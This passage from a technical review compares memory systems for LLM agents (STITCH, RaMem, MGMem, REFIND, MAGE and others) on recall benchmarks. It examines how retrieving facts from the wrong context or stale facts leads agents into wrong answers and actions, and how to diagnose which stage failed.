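1. **Label the goal.** The model reads the new step, the recent history and the previous goal label. It keeps a label such as "Day 2 itinerary" until the goal seems to change, then writes a new one.
2. **Label the action.** The model picks a type such as "price inquiry" from a list. It drafts the list from the first 50 steps, adds a type when none fits, and merges near-duplicates every 50 steps.
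3. **Label the details.** The model notes which kinds of information matter in the step, such as "price" or "rating". The paper calls these key entity types.
4. **Resolve references.** If a step reads "Book it", the model looks up earlier steps with the same goal or a compatible action and replaces "it" with the name of the hotel.
5. **Store the record.** The record contains the original step, its labels and a short summary.

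When a question comes in, the model sees it next to the lists of existing labels and chooses the labels that a useful record should have. These form a filter with a set of goals $G$, a set of actions $A$ and a set of detail types $D$. In simplified notation, a record with goal $g$, action $a$ and detail types $d$ gets

$$n = [g \in G] + [a \in A] + |d \cap D|$$

matches, where a bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. STITCH ranks records by $n$ and uses embedding similarity only to break ties. It returns up to 40 records, within the 4,096-token limit that applied to all retrieval systems in CAME-Bench.

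Suppose a user asks what the Harbour Hotel costs on Day 2, and the model chooses the goal "Day 2 itinerary", the action "price inquiry" and the detail "price". The records might then score as follows:

| Record | Goal label | Action label | Detail label | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 12: $140 | Day 1 itinerary | Price inquiry | Price | 2 |
| Step 15: hotel rejected | Day 1 itinerary | Rejection | None | 0 |
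| Step 48: $165 | Day 2 itinerary | Price inquiry | Price | 3 |
| Step 95: $180 | Day 2 itinerary | Price change | Price | 2 |

The goal label ranks the first Day 2 price, $165, above the Day 1 price, as intended. But $165 is outdated, and the current price of $180 only ties with the Day 1 price. If the filter had also included "price change", both Day 2 prices would have three matches and similarity would decide between them. Goal labels can therefore prevent recall from the wrong context and still leave the agent with an outdated answer. With room for 40 records, all three prices would probably reach the reader, which could choose between them using the goals in the summaries and the order of the steps.

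The labels also include the type "price" but not the name "Harbour Hotel", so the price record for every hotel the agent priced for Day 2 gets three matches, and the name is used only to break ties. If the agent had priced 50 hotels for Day 2, the $180 record, which has two matches, would rank below the top 40.

### Scores on CAME-Bench

STITCH scored highest at all three lengths of CAME-Bench, where the same places and evidence recur under different goals. The table gives F1:

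| System | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| STITCH | 0.844 | 0.682 | 0.592 |
| Best other system | 0.804 (GPT-5-mini, full history) | 0.566 (GPT-5-mini, full history) | 0.236 (SeCom) |

The lead on short histories is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. The paper's abstract gives the improvement over the strongest baseline as 35.6%, but this is the difference in percentage points between 59.2 and 23.6. In relative terms, STITCH's score on the long histories is about 150% higher than SeCom's (the paper's text gives 100%).

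STITCH's advantage must come partly from something other than finding more of the evidence. On short histories, STITCH returned 42% of the listed evidence and RAPTOR returned 69%, yet STITCH scored far higher. On long histories, STITCH returned 29% and HippoRAG 2 returned 22%, but their F1 scores were much further apart, at 0.592 and 0.186. STITCH may send the reader fewer misleading records, or its summaries may be easier to use because they name the hotel and the goal. Giving another system STITCH's rewritten records without its labels would help separate these explanations.

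The scores also depend on the language model. Yang, Jiang and colleagues repeated the test with weaker models:

| Model and system | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, full history | 0.712 | 0.362 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, SeCom | 0.458 | 0.219 | 0.222 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, STITCH | 0.555 | 0.440 | 0.308 |
| GPT-4o-mini, full history | 0.315 | 0.075 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SeCom | 0.458 | 0.219 | 0.222 |
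| GPT-4o-mini, STITCH | 0.561 | 0.397 | 0.346 |

They conclude that the gains come mainly from the labelling scheme and not from one particular model. STITCH beat SeCom every time, but with GPT-4.1-mini its lead on the long histories is only 0.09, or about five questions out of 61. Its score there is also roughly half its score with GPT-5-mini, so good labels seem to require a capable model to produce them.

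### Which labels matter

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers removed one at a time:

| Version of STITCH | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.844 | 0.682 | 0.592 |
| Without goal labels | 0.463 | 0.257 | 0.213 |
| Without resolving references | 0.578 | 0.489 | 0.404 |
| Without detail labels | 0.735 | 0.511 | 0.458 |
| Without action labels | 0.753 | 0.527 | 0.273 |

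Without goal labels, STITCH scores slightly below SeCom on both the short and the long histories, so nearly all of its advantage there depends on the labels. This is the best evidence that knowing the goal helps an agent find the right record. But the experiment probably overstates how much the labels help on their own. STITCH also uses them to resolve references, so removing them harms that step too. And because STITCH still ranks records by number of matches before similarity, a version without goal labels would put price inquiries from every day ahead of a record that similarity alone might have ranked higher. A fairer test would add a goal label to each record in a plain embedding search and measure the gain.

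Replacing words like "it" with the name they refer to matters because a price attached to "it" is hard to find. The rewritten records contained the correct name 97.4% of the time in short travel histories, but only 79.2% in medium histories and 81.1% in long ones.

On long histories, action labels made the second-largest difference, after goal labels, but they were less reliable for questions that require a complete plan. A plan's steps include searches, comparisons and bookings, and filtering for one or two of these actions ranks the others lower.

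### When the labels are wrong

Goal labels work only if the model notices where one goal ends and the next begins. By default, STITCH uses a window of 50 turns for this. The researchers also tried windows of 10 and 100 turns on one history of each length. Here is F1 on factual recall, such as a hotel's price on a particular day:

| Window | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 0.533 | 0.233 | 0.467 |
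| 50 turns | 1.000 | 0.533 | 0.800 |
| 100 turns | 0.267 | 0.000 | 0.267 |

If the window is too wide, the model merges neighbouring goals, so Day 1 and Day 2 can get the same label. If it is too narrow, the model splits one goal into several, which breaks the chains that multi-hop questions depend on. On the long history, F1 on multi-hop questions fell from 0.904 to 0.558 with the 10-turn window.

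Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe the 50-turn window as a general default that they did not tune for each setting. The score drops steeply on both sides of that default, though the exact figures are rough because each history has only a few questions of each type. An agent whose goals last five or five hundred steps may well need a different window, and it can't measure which one is right without test questions.

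The model can also choose the wrong labels for the question. For 66% of travel questions and 50% of debate questions, at least one correct step was among those with the most matches, but no correct step matched every label in the filter. A judge model examined the labels chosen for questions that STITCH got wrong. In 78.4% of these cases, the filter included a label that nothing in the question justified, and in 71.8% it included one that was too broad or too narrow; some had both faults. The model sees all the labels from the trajectory and tends to pick those typical of the conversation. Asked about "the hotel", for instance, it might choose "Day 1 itinerary" because most of the talk about hotels took place under that label.

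Hippocam, the system that Zeng and colleagues tested on interleaved tasks, avoids the choice between broad and narrow goals by nesting them. The goal of planning the trip might contain planning Day 2, which contains finding a hotel, so a message about a hotel belongs to all three goals. Each goal has a stated purpose, conditions for success or failure, and a first message. Before every call to the agent's model, another component checks whether to open or close a goal and gives the agent its next objective. Hippocam's large lead on those tasks suggests that this kind of structure helps, although the lead reflects the whole system and not only the nested goals.

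For coding agents, the natural unit of memory may be a phase of the work. *REM* (2026) tested this on 99 bug-fixing tasks, each with one related trajectory among 300 solved ones. A document organised by phases led to the related trajectory more often than the records of any existing memory system did. LangMem, which stores short extracted facts, ranked the related trajectory first for 55.6% of the tasks. But finding a similar past task is easier than choosing between two facts from the same task, because the whole task can serve as a clue.

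In PRISM, Peng and colleagues use "intent" to mean the type of question rather than the agent's goal. A question with "when" makes the search favour links about time, and one with "why" makes it favour links about causes. Intent in this sense would not distinguish a question about the Day 1 price from one about the Day 2 price.

### Cost and ordinary conversations

Writing STITCH's labels takes many tokens. The paper reports 6,100 tokens for writing to memory on short histories and 3,200 on long ones. These are presumably averages per step, because 6,100 tokens would not cover reading a 23,000-token history once. Answering a question then takes only about 1,900 tokens on a long history, compared with 266,100 for GPT-5-mini reading the full text. If a long history has 1,000 steps, labelling it would take 3.2 million tokens, and the savings would offset that after about 12 questions. An agent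 that rarely needs its history would use fewer tokens by rereading the full text each time.

Labels also help less when a conversation has no clear goals. On LoCoMo, STITCH answered 70.3% of questions correctly, behind A-Mem (73.1%), HippoRAG 2 (72.5%) and GPT-5-mini with the full conversation (81.1%). The researchers read through 60 of STITCH's errors:

| Cause of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| The labels did not capture what the question was about | 53.3% |
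| The dialogue contained conflicting or updated facts | 21.7% |
| STITCH found the right record but ranked it below records with more matches | 16.7% |
| The summary had lost the context | 8.3% |

People in LoCoMo chat about their lives, and a remark about a friend's necklace does not serve any goal that a label could name.

The paper also reports that STITCH scored highest on LongMemEval, but the samples were very small. On 50 questions from LongMemEval-S, STITCH scored 86% and GraphRAG 84%, a difference of one question. On 15 questions from a longer version, STITCH answered two more questions correctly than the next-best systems.

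### Labels for time and session

RaMem keeps more conventional information with each record: the date of the event, the date of the session, the participants, the location, the entities and the topic. It stores the two dates separately because a user may mention in June something that happened in March.

When a question arrives, a language model separates what the user wants to know from the conditions that valid evidence must meet. For "What did Sarah decide after the appointment in late March?", the user wants to know Sarah's decision, and the evidence must concern Sarah and date from after an appointment in late March. The model also receives the first and last dates of the history, so it can turn phrases like "last August" into actual dates.

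RaMem applies a time condition only if the question contains an expression of time and the model can convert it into a date range. Otherwise it runs an ordinary search by meaning and keywords. If the range runs from $t_1$ to $t_2$, a record from a session that lasted from $s_1$ to $s_2$ qualifies when the two periods overlap:

$$s_1 \leq t_2 + 5 \text{ days} \quad \text{and} \quad s_2 \geq t_1 - 5 \text{ days}$$

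The five days allow for people who mention an event shortly before or after it happens. Qualifying records go to the top of the list, and the other search results follow as a fallback. A wrong date range therefore pushes the right record down but does not always remove it. The reader sees each record with its dates and other fields.

Yang, Kan and colleagues report average F1 gains of more than ten points over SimpleMem on LoCoMo with three of four language models. Much of this comes from the arithmetic. For RaMem, they averaged over all questions, which gives the large and comparatively easy single-hop category the most weight. For SimpleMem, they averaged the four category scores equally. The table shows the gain as published, the gain with all four categories weighted equally for both systems, and the gain when the researchers ran both systems in the same software:

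| Language model | As published | Same averaging | Same software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.6 | 7.4 | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.0 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.1 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.7 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

The last column, which is the fairest comparison, shows a modest improvement. Retrieval improved more than the answers. With GPT-4.1-mini, the verified record was in the top ten for 75.5% of questions, up from 69.0%, and context distractors ranked first less often. On LongMemEval-S, RaMem scored 80.2% against SimpleMem's 76.9%, but for that test the researchers added a fallback that searches the original messages, so we can't credit the whole gain to time labels.

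### Shuffling the time labels

A more revealing experiment swapped the time labels between records but left each record's text unchanged. This would have made little difference if RaMem had gained only from having more text in its prompt. The table shows results with GPT-4.1-mini on the 212 questions that triggered a time condition. The middle row comes from a separate run without the session information.

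| Time labels | Verified record in top ten | Distractor ranked first | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.807 | 26.4% | 0.601 |
| Session information removed | 0.571 | 51.9% | 0.560 |
| Shuffled | 0.236 | 81.6% | 0.499 |

Correct labels raised recall in the top ten by about 24 percentage points compared with no session information, and wrong labels lowered it by about 34. An agent that often records the wrong date might therefore do better without this kind of filter. Shuffling the entity or topic labels made little difference (0.797 and 0.802), so in practice RaMem is a memory organised by time, although it also stores other fields.

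F1 fell much less than recall. RaMem normally passes about 44 records to the reader, so a record that drops out of the top ten can still contribute to the answer. F1 would presumably fall more in a system with room for only ten records.

Showing the labels to the reader helps too. When the researchers used the time labels for the search but hid the structured fields from the reader, F1 on these questions fell from 0.596 to 0.563 with GPT-4.1-mini and from 0.523 to 0.425 with Qwen3-8B. StaleBench also found that readers did far better on facts that change when they could see the year of each statement.

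Only 14% of the verified questions triggered a time condition. For the rest, RaMem relies on ordinary search and on the reader using the extra fields well.

### What each kind of label can separate

If the user plans both days of the trip in one sitting, the $140 and $165 records share a session, so RaMem's filter treats them alike. "Day 2" also refers to the date of the stay, not the date of the conversation. If the model converts it into a date in July, RaMem searches for July sessions, finds none because the user planned the trip in May, and falls back on similarity. The event date stored with each record could still help the reader, but the filter does not use it to select records.

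Goal labels have the opposite weakness. The $165 and $180 prices both belong to "Day 2 itinerary", and only time can separate them. The table sets out what each kind of label could do in principle, assuming that the labels are correct:

| Records that compete | Goal labels | Session dates |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 and Day 2 prices from one session | Separate them | Cannot separate them |
| Old and new Day 2 prices from sessions a month apart | Cannot separate them | Separate them if the question implies a date |
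| Old and new Day 2 prices from one session | Cannot separate them | Cannot separate them; the order of steps can |
| Prices for trips planned in different months | Separate them | Separate them if the question implies a date |

A memory could store goal and episode labels as well as the step number. Yang, Kan and colleagues themselves list changing task goals among the kinds of context that may need a richer representation than RaMem's. STITCH keeps a timestamp with every step but does not rank by it. Nobody seems to have combined the two approaches or tested them on the same questions. Tests on LoCoMo and LongMemEval could not show which works better, because neither benchmark was built around goals that compete for the same entities.

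Time labels are easier to produce and more reliable than goal labels, since a chat system records when each session begins and ends. A model has to infer goal labels, and two models might divide the same conversation differently. Session dates may be enough for an assistant that talks with a user once a day about one thing at a time. An agent that works on several goals within an hour needs something like STITCH's labels.

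### Keeping the source

A wrong label does less damage if the memory keeps its provenance, a record of where it came from, so that the agent can return to the original text. STITCH keeps the original step next to its labels and summary. PRISM uses a graph to find relevant passages but gives the model the original conversation to read.

*MGMem* (Huang, Tong and Xia, 2026) goes further and uses no generative model to process the text before a question arrives. A conventional language parser picks out names, objects, activities and dates, and MGMem records which stretches of conversation mention each one. It starts a new stretch where the topic seems to shift. To answer a question, it looks up the question's terms and gives rare ones more weight. If a term has no exact match, MGMem first tries terms that have occurred alongside the question's subject. It then passes the five best stretches,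 in their original wording, to the model that answers the question.

On LoCoMo, MGMem answered 75.9% of questions correctly with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. EMem, the best of the compared systems that rewrite conversations with a language model, reached 73.3%. Indexing all ten conversations took MGMem about three minutes and EMem 47 minutes. On LongMemEval-S, however, MGMem scored 72.6%, slightly below the 74.6% scored by plain keyword search with BM25.

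The original wording lets a person check an answer against its source. When the researchers audited 200 of MGMem's answers, the retrieved text supported 94% of them. But the wording doesn't show which source applies. Huang and colleagues found that when MGMem got single-hop questions wrong even though the right stretch was among the five, the reader had sometimes mixed up several stretches about the same subject. For the hotel, the reader could mix up the Day 1 and Day 2 discussions even if both were quoted exactly.

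### Can stronger models or repeated searches replace labels?

A model doesn't need labels if it can read the whole history and keep similar facts apart. GPT-5-mini came close to STITCH on the short histories in CAME-Bench and beat it on LoCoMo. GPT-4.1-mini did better on the short histories when it read everything than when it used STITCH. Given GPT-6 Astra's MRCR results, a current model might also handle the medium histories, where GPT-5-mini fell behind.

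Results for full-history reading vary widely between papers. With GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, Huang and colleagues measured 15.1% and Yang, Jiang and colleagues measured 57.1%. Peng and colleagues list 48.1%, but their category scores imply an overall score of 57.7%. The 15.1% therefore looks specific to Huang and colleagues' setup. Many of the errors there were refusals, in which the model wrongly replied that the conversation did not mention an event. Comparing a memory system with such a weak baseline makes external memory look more necessary than it is.

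An agent can also search the original log repeatedly, the way people look for an old message in a chat app. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, built a system called REFIND to test how well this works without summaries, embeddings or labels. The agent searches by keyword up to four times. It can limit a search to certain dates and change its keywords after reading each set of results. Every search returns five exchanges, with two neighbouring exchanges on either side. The agent copies useful passages into notes, and the model writes the answer from those notes.

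With the same model and LongMemEval subsets that Yang, Jiang and colleagues used, REFIND averaged 93.2% on the 50-question subset and 89.3% on the 15-question subset over five runs, compared with STITCH's published 86.0% and 80.0%. An agent can therefore reach STITCH's level on this test without labels, but leads of three or four questions on the first subset and one or two on the second are too small to show that REFIND is better. In a larger comparison with GPT-4o-mini, REFIND averaged 58.2% over six tasks, ahead of HippoRAG 2 at 53.2% and a single BM25 search at 48.8%.

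Li, Zhang and colleagues did not test CAME-Bench, which would be harder for repeated keyword searches. After a search, REFIND skips every session it has already returned, on the assumption that the rest of a session adds little. If the user planned both days in one session and the first search returned the Day 1 price, later searches could not reach the Day 2 price. The price messages in CAME-Bench also often leave out the name of the restaurant or hotel, which may appear many turns earlier. Two neighbouring exchanges would not always include the name, whereas STITCH tries to fill it in before storing the record.

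REFIND did worst on chains of facts in which later facts replace earlier ones. It answered 8.8% of those questions correctly, though no other system in the comparison did better than 7%. GPT-4o-mini controlled the searches in that test, and a stronger model might choose better keywords. Letting REFIND revisit a session would also be simple. Testing that version, and a late-2026 model given the full history, on the long CAME-Bench set would show whether agents still gain from goal labels or whether STITCH mostly made up for weaknesses in the models of its time.

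## Does wrong recall lead to wrong actions?

If a user asks what the Harbour Hotel costs on Day 2 and the agent answers $140 instead of $180, the user can still catch the mistake. An agent that books hotels by itself may book the room because $140 fits the budget, and the user finds out when the hotel charges $180. In several experiments, agents did worse with memory than without it, but in others, agents coped well with a memory full of bad records.

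Blaming memory for a failure requires knowing what the agent would have done without it. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) counts a memory as harmful only if acting on it makes the outcome worse. By this definition, a record that the agent retrieves but doesn't use is harmless, and a failed task alone doesn't show that memory caused the failure. Inhar (2026), in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression*, defines interference as the difference in an agent's behavior before and after a memory update. That difference can be an improvement, so showing harm also requires a task score.

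### Copying a procedure that no longer fits

ALFWorld is a simulated home where an agent does chores by typing commands. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, gave agents records of successful past runs for 134 ALFWorld tasks. The records came from an older setup, so a few of the commands had an outdated form. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed:

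| Model | No retrieved records | Old records | Old records with corrected commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 72.4% | 20.1% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.4% | 59.7% | Not reported |

The correction changed only 19 of 877 lines. All the records described real successes at similar tasks, but a few outdated commands in them made the smallest model fail most of the time. With the records, GPT-5.4-mini failed 38 tasks that it had completed without them, and completed 13 that it had failed without them. When Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B fresh records from the current setup, it completed 79.9% of the tasks, so using memory did not in itself cause the failures.

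Outdated commands are closer to stale answers than to recall from the wrong context. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of wrong-context recall in Hermes, an open-source agent with its own memory. On ScienceWorld's simulated science tasks about finding living things, Hermes retrieved a procedure for a similar task with the opposite goal and followed it exactly. It scored −100 with one language model and −80 with another, although an agent without memory solved the tasks.

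Their own system, STRATA, links procedures with opposite goals and warns the agent not to confuse them. Without these warnings, its ScienceWorld score fell from 96.7 to 78.7. But the score is an average over only 23 tasks, so two tasks falling from 100 to −100 could account for 17.4 of the 18 points lost. STRATA also recognises only two pairs of opposites, heat/cool and create/delete, and neither obviously applies to finding living things.

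Hermes was the exception in this comparison. The other six memory systems, including STRATA, beat the agent without memory on every benchmark.

### How a wrong step becomes a new record

Many agents store what they did as an example for later tasks. Suppose the agent books the Harbour Hotel for Day 2 because it recalled the Day 1 price, then saves the booking as a success. The next time a user wants a hotel under $150, a search of the agent's memory may return that booking, and the agent may copy it.

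A simple model shows how such errors can build up. Say the agent copies a retrieved record with probability $c$ and otherwise works out the task itself, with error rate $e$. Even a correct record belongs to the wrong context with probability $m$, and copying it then gives a wrong result. If the agent stores every run, its long-run error rate $x$ satisfies

$$x = c\,\big(x + (1 - x)\,m\big) + (1 - c)\,e \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{cm + (1 - c)\,e}{1 - c\,(1 - m)}$$

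With $c = 0.8$ and $e = 0.1$, an agent that never confuses contexts settles at 10% errors, the same as with no memory, because copying alone passes errors on without adding any. If 5% of correct records come from the wrong context, the error rate rises to 25%, because the agent stores each mix-up and copies it again. If the agent stores only correct runs, the rate is 6%. So even a small rate of wrong-context recall can make an agent with memory less accurate than one without it, and checking runs before storing them can reverse this.

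Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found a similar pattern in three agents running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 to 180 examples.

| What the agent stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
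| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that an automatic check approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that agree with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The last row uses an answer key, which a working agent would not have, in place of a careful human reviewer. The automatic check helped a lot on health records, but the driving agent would have done better if it had stored nothing.

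Xiong and colleagues also found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern they call experience-following. This correlation does not prove copying, because similar tasks often need similar outputs, but a further experiment with the driving agent showed that errors in memory were causing new errors. The agent retrieved the same examples as before, but the researchers replaced each stored path with the correct one. Performance improved at once, and when the agent stored every run, the gap between the original and corrected versions grew over time.

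An agent can also draw the wrong lesson from a failure. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) traced how agents turned failed attempts into advice for later tasks. Some agents misread what had gone wrong and saved their mistaken explanation as a rule for action. Storing only successful runs would not catch this, since the rule comes from a run already known to have failed.

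### Finding the records that do the harm

*When Memories Collide* tests agents that move from one subject area to another, when memories from the old area can disrupt work in the new one. A minority of stored items caused most of the harm, so an agent might need to restrict only a few of them instead of clearing its whole memory.

The proposed fix, AIM (Associative Interference-aware Memory), needs no training and has three parts. Sparse encoding represents each memory with a small number of features, so that memories overlap less. A ledger tracks how much interference each memory causes, and adaptive gating regulates which memories the agent uses. In the main experiments, sparse encoding substantially reduced interference between areas, and AIM was more accurate under a heavy memory load than any other system tested. In follow-up experiments with a different model, however, most of the benefit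 came from the ledger, and how well the model tolerated irrelevant text depended on the subject. The evidence is therefore stronger for tracking each memory's effects than for sparse encoding.

Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that tracks the results of using each stored record and deletes the record if the agent has used it several times with poor results on average. The rule's effect depended on how those results were judged. With the answer key as judge, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. With the automatic judge, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

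A single score per record also works better for some errors than for others. If most tasks concern Day 2, a ledger could suppress the $140 record even though it is still correct for Day 1. To avoid this, the ledger would need a separate score for each goal.

### Buying the wrong ottoman

*Beyond Semantic Organization* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes two purchases that show how a bad search leads to a bad action. Both come from a simulated web shop in MemoryArena, a set of long tasks whose steps depend on one another.

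In one task, the agent had bought a black leather loveseat and needed a matching footrest. The rules required leather to go with leather, never velvet. mem0 returned velvet sofas the agent had considered, and not the loveseat it had bought. The agent concluded that the seat was velvet and bought a velvet ottoman. In the other task, the agent had bought red food colouring, which the rules paired with gold. SimpleMem returned a "Mermaid" cake mix the agent had looked at but not bought. The agent reasoned that mermaids suggest blue and that blue goes with silver, so it bought silver sprinkles.

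Both mistakes combine a miss with a context distractor. The search did not return the actual purchase, and a rejected candidate took its place. Chen and colleagues argue that this is likely whenever a memory ranks records by similarity, because such a memory stores abandoned and successful attempts together.

Their alternative, MAGE, organises memory by the order of events. It keeps a tree of the agent's steps and maintains it with four operations:

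1. **Grow** adds each new action and its result.
2. **Compress** replaces the steps of a finished subtask with a summary.
3. **Maintain** has a language model check the summary and the steps behind it against the task.
4. **Revise** returns to an earlier point if something is wrong and starts a new branch from there.

The agent sees the path from the start of the task to its current step, plus hints about branches it has abandoned. The table shows how many tasks each method completed with Qwen3.6-27B:

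| Method | Shopping | Group travel | Web search | Maths | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 39.3% | 15.2% | 56.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% |
| Full history in the prompt | 33.3% | 5.2% | 48.4% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 20.7% | 9.6% | 36.2% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| mem0 | 19.3% | 2.6% | 35.3% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| SimpleMem | 16.0% | 2.2% | 35.8% | 40.0% | 55.0% |

In shopping, MAGE beat the full history by nine tasks out of 150, which could be chance, but it also led with two other language models. On average, it used 55.1% fewer tokens than the full history. Without the Maintain step, MAGE's score fell to 32.7% in shopping and 10.0% in travel, so checking summaries before using them seems to matter.

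The full history contains every rejected sofa too, yet the model shopped better with it than with any of the similarity-based systems. The failures therefore come partly from information the search leaves out. Chen and colleagues picked the two purchases to illustrate their argument and did not count how many failures involved a wrong record.

MAGE also solves only part of the hotel problem. It separates abandoned attempts from the current plan, but the Day 1 and Day 2 prices both belong to the current plan, so the agent would see both and still have to choose between them.

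### Knowing the new fact and acting on the old one

In *STALE*, CUPMem usually recognised that a user's situation had changed but often gave advice that ignored the change. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) reports that the new information was in the model's context in 67.8% of those failures.

They blame the usual method of checking answers, which compares each claim in a draft with the evidence. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, a draft that suggests weekend activities in Seattle may never state that the user lives there. When GPT-5.5 checked drafts this way, it caught the outdated assumption in 88% of answers to direct questions but only 38% of answers to practical requests.

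Their system, StateAuditor, also works in the other direction. It lists what has changed about the user and asks whether the draft fits each current value. A language model proposes changes, such as "Seattle, then Austin", and quotes a record for each value. Ordinary code checks that both quotations exist and that the new one is later. The system then rewrites the draft. On all 400 *STALE* scenarios, the shares of acceptable answers were:

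| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without a check | 45.3% | 17.0% | 56.3% | 39.5% |
| Earlier version of the auditor | 73.5% | 66.0% | 66.3% | 68.6% |
| StateAuditor | 71.5% | 71.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |

A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the proposed changes, scored 69.2%, so most of the gain over the earlier version comes from stating explicitly what changed.

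When a user's situation had not changed, StateAuditor rewrote 80% of the answers, mostly to add an unnecessary question. A version that only repairs outdated assumptions rewrote 3% and still scored 72.3% overall. Sun and He also stress that their code checks the source and time of a quotation, but not whether the new fact replaces the old one. Like mem0, it could therefore treat the Day 2 price as an update of the Day 1 price. StateAuditor did not improve results on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

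### When bad records do little harm

In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) built TraceRetain to stop useless records from crowding out useful ones, but found that ordinary ALFWorld tasks did not have this problem. With GPT-5-mini, an agent that kept every record solved an average of 97.5 out of 100 tasks, compared with 86 for an agent without memory. Deleting records selectively did not improve on keeping them all.

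Reddy added three failed attempts at the same task after every real record, so that 75% of the memory was noise. Reddy counted a retrieved record as relevant if it described a success at the same or a closely related task.

| Memory | Relevant records in top five, clean | Relevant records in top five, noisy | Tasks solved with noise, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 88 |
| Keep everything | 20.2% | 12.4% | 95 |
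| Keep the newest 50 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 94 |
| TraceRetain, best version | 16.9% | 16.6% | 97 |

The agent that kept the newest 50 records lost three-quarters of its relevant results and still solved 94 tasks, so retrieval scores can greatly overstate the harm to an agent's actions. This is possibly because each record included its outcome, so the model could see that an attempt had failed and avoid copying it. The old records in the other ALFWorld experiment were all successes, so the model had no such warning. GPT-5-mini also solves most of these tasks unaided, which leaves little room for memory to help or harm. The noisy test was run only once.

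The kind of record seems to matter more than the number of records. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, added memories to travel-planning scenarios without changing the correct decision. Harmless additions had little effect, but repeated mentions of an old choice, or a rival value for the same choice, made the agent much less likely to adopt a valid update. A second price for the Harbour Hotel is a rival value of this kind, unlike a failed attempt to clean a mug.

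Coding agents can benefit from memories of quite different work. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini memories from other coding benchmarks. General lessons, which contain fewer details that the agent could copy into the wrong place, raised its average score on six benchmarks from 52.3% to 56.0%. Raw logs of commands raised the average only to 53.4%, and lowered the score on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, from 31.5% to 27.0%.

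### Cases outside the laboratory

No published account seems to trace damage by a deployed coding, web or customer-service agent to recall from the wrong context. The lack of such accounts doesn't mean the damage is rare. To trace it, an investigator would need a log of what the agent retrieved, and would ideally rerun the task without the suspect record.

In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, the closest thing to a field study, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) read the scripts and notes that an agent wrote while it played puzzle games without instructions. In one game, the control that brings two markers together reverses at level 5 and again at level 6. In all three runs with Claude Opus 5, the agent carried the level 4 direction into level 5, where it was wrong.

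In two runs, the agent then rewrote its script so that it had to supply the direction at each level, and at level 6 it found the right one within a few moves. In the third run, it only changed the stored value and repeated the mistake at level 6. A travel agent could apply the same fix with a script that requires it to enter the day for each price lookup.

The run with the repeated mistake still cleared all 183 levels of the 25 games and had the highest efficiency score of the seven runs in the study, 99.95%. The game showed the agent immediately when a move had failed, and the agent could correct it with another move. An agent that makes the wrong non-refundable hotel booking would not see the mistake immediately and could not reverse it.

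## How can one tell which stage failed?

When an agent wrongly quotes $140 for the Harbour Hotel on Day 2, the error may have started in writing, retrieval or reading, and each needs a different fix. The answer alone does not show which stage failed, so an investigator has to check them in order.

### Four questions to ask

| Question | Record to inspect | Intervention that tests it |
|---|---|---|
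| Did the agent store the fact with its context? | Everything in memory when the user asked | Give the reader the original message instead of the stored record |
| Did the search return it? | The search results for this question | Give the reader the stored record directly |
| Did a rival from another context come with it? | The same results, labelled by goal, episode and date | Remove only the rivals |
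| Did the reader choose correctly? | The full prompt and the answer | Give the reader only the correct evidence |

A record that reads "Harbour Hotel: $180" without the day fails the first check, even though it contains the price. If retrieval returns both $180 and $140 and the agent answers $140, the reader chose the wrong price, but the investigator still has to find out whether the presence of the $140 price caused the error.

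The evidence an agent cites may not show which stage failed. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant whose memory labels a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When a user asks for photos of frangipani, the assistant retrieves that record, cites it and returns the wrong photo. The search and the citation both look fine because the error began when the assistant wrote the record.

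### MemFail's checks

Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, automate most of this procedure. A judge model sees the question, the correct answer, everything in memory and everything the search returned. For each fact that the question needs, it makes four checks:

1. **Storage.** Does the memory contain any trace of the fact?
2. **Summary.** Did the critical details survive?
3. **Retrieval.** Was the record among the top k?
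4. **Reasoning.** Did the model that wrote the answer use it correctly?

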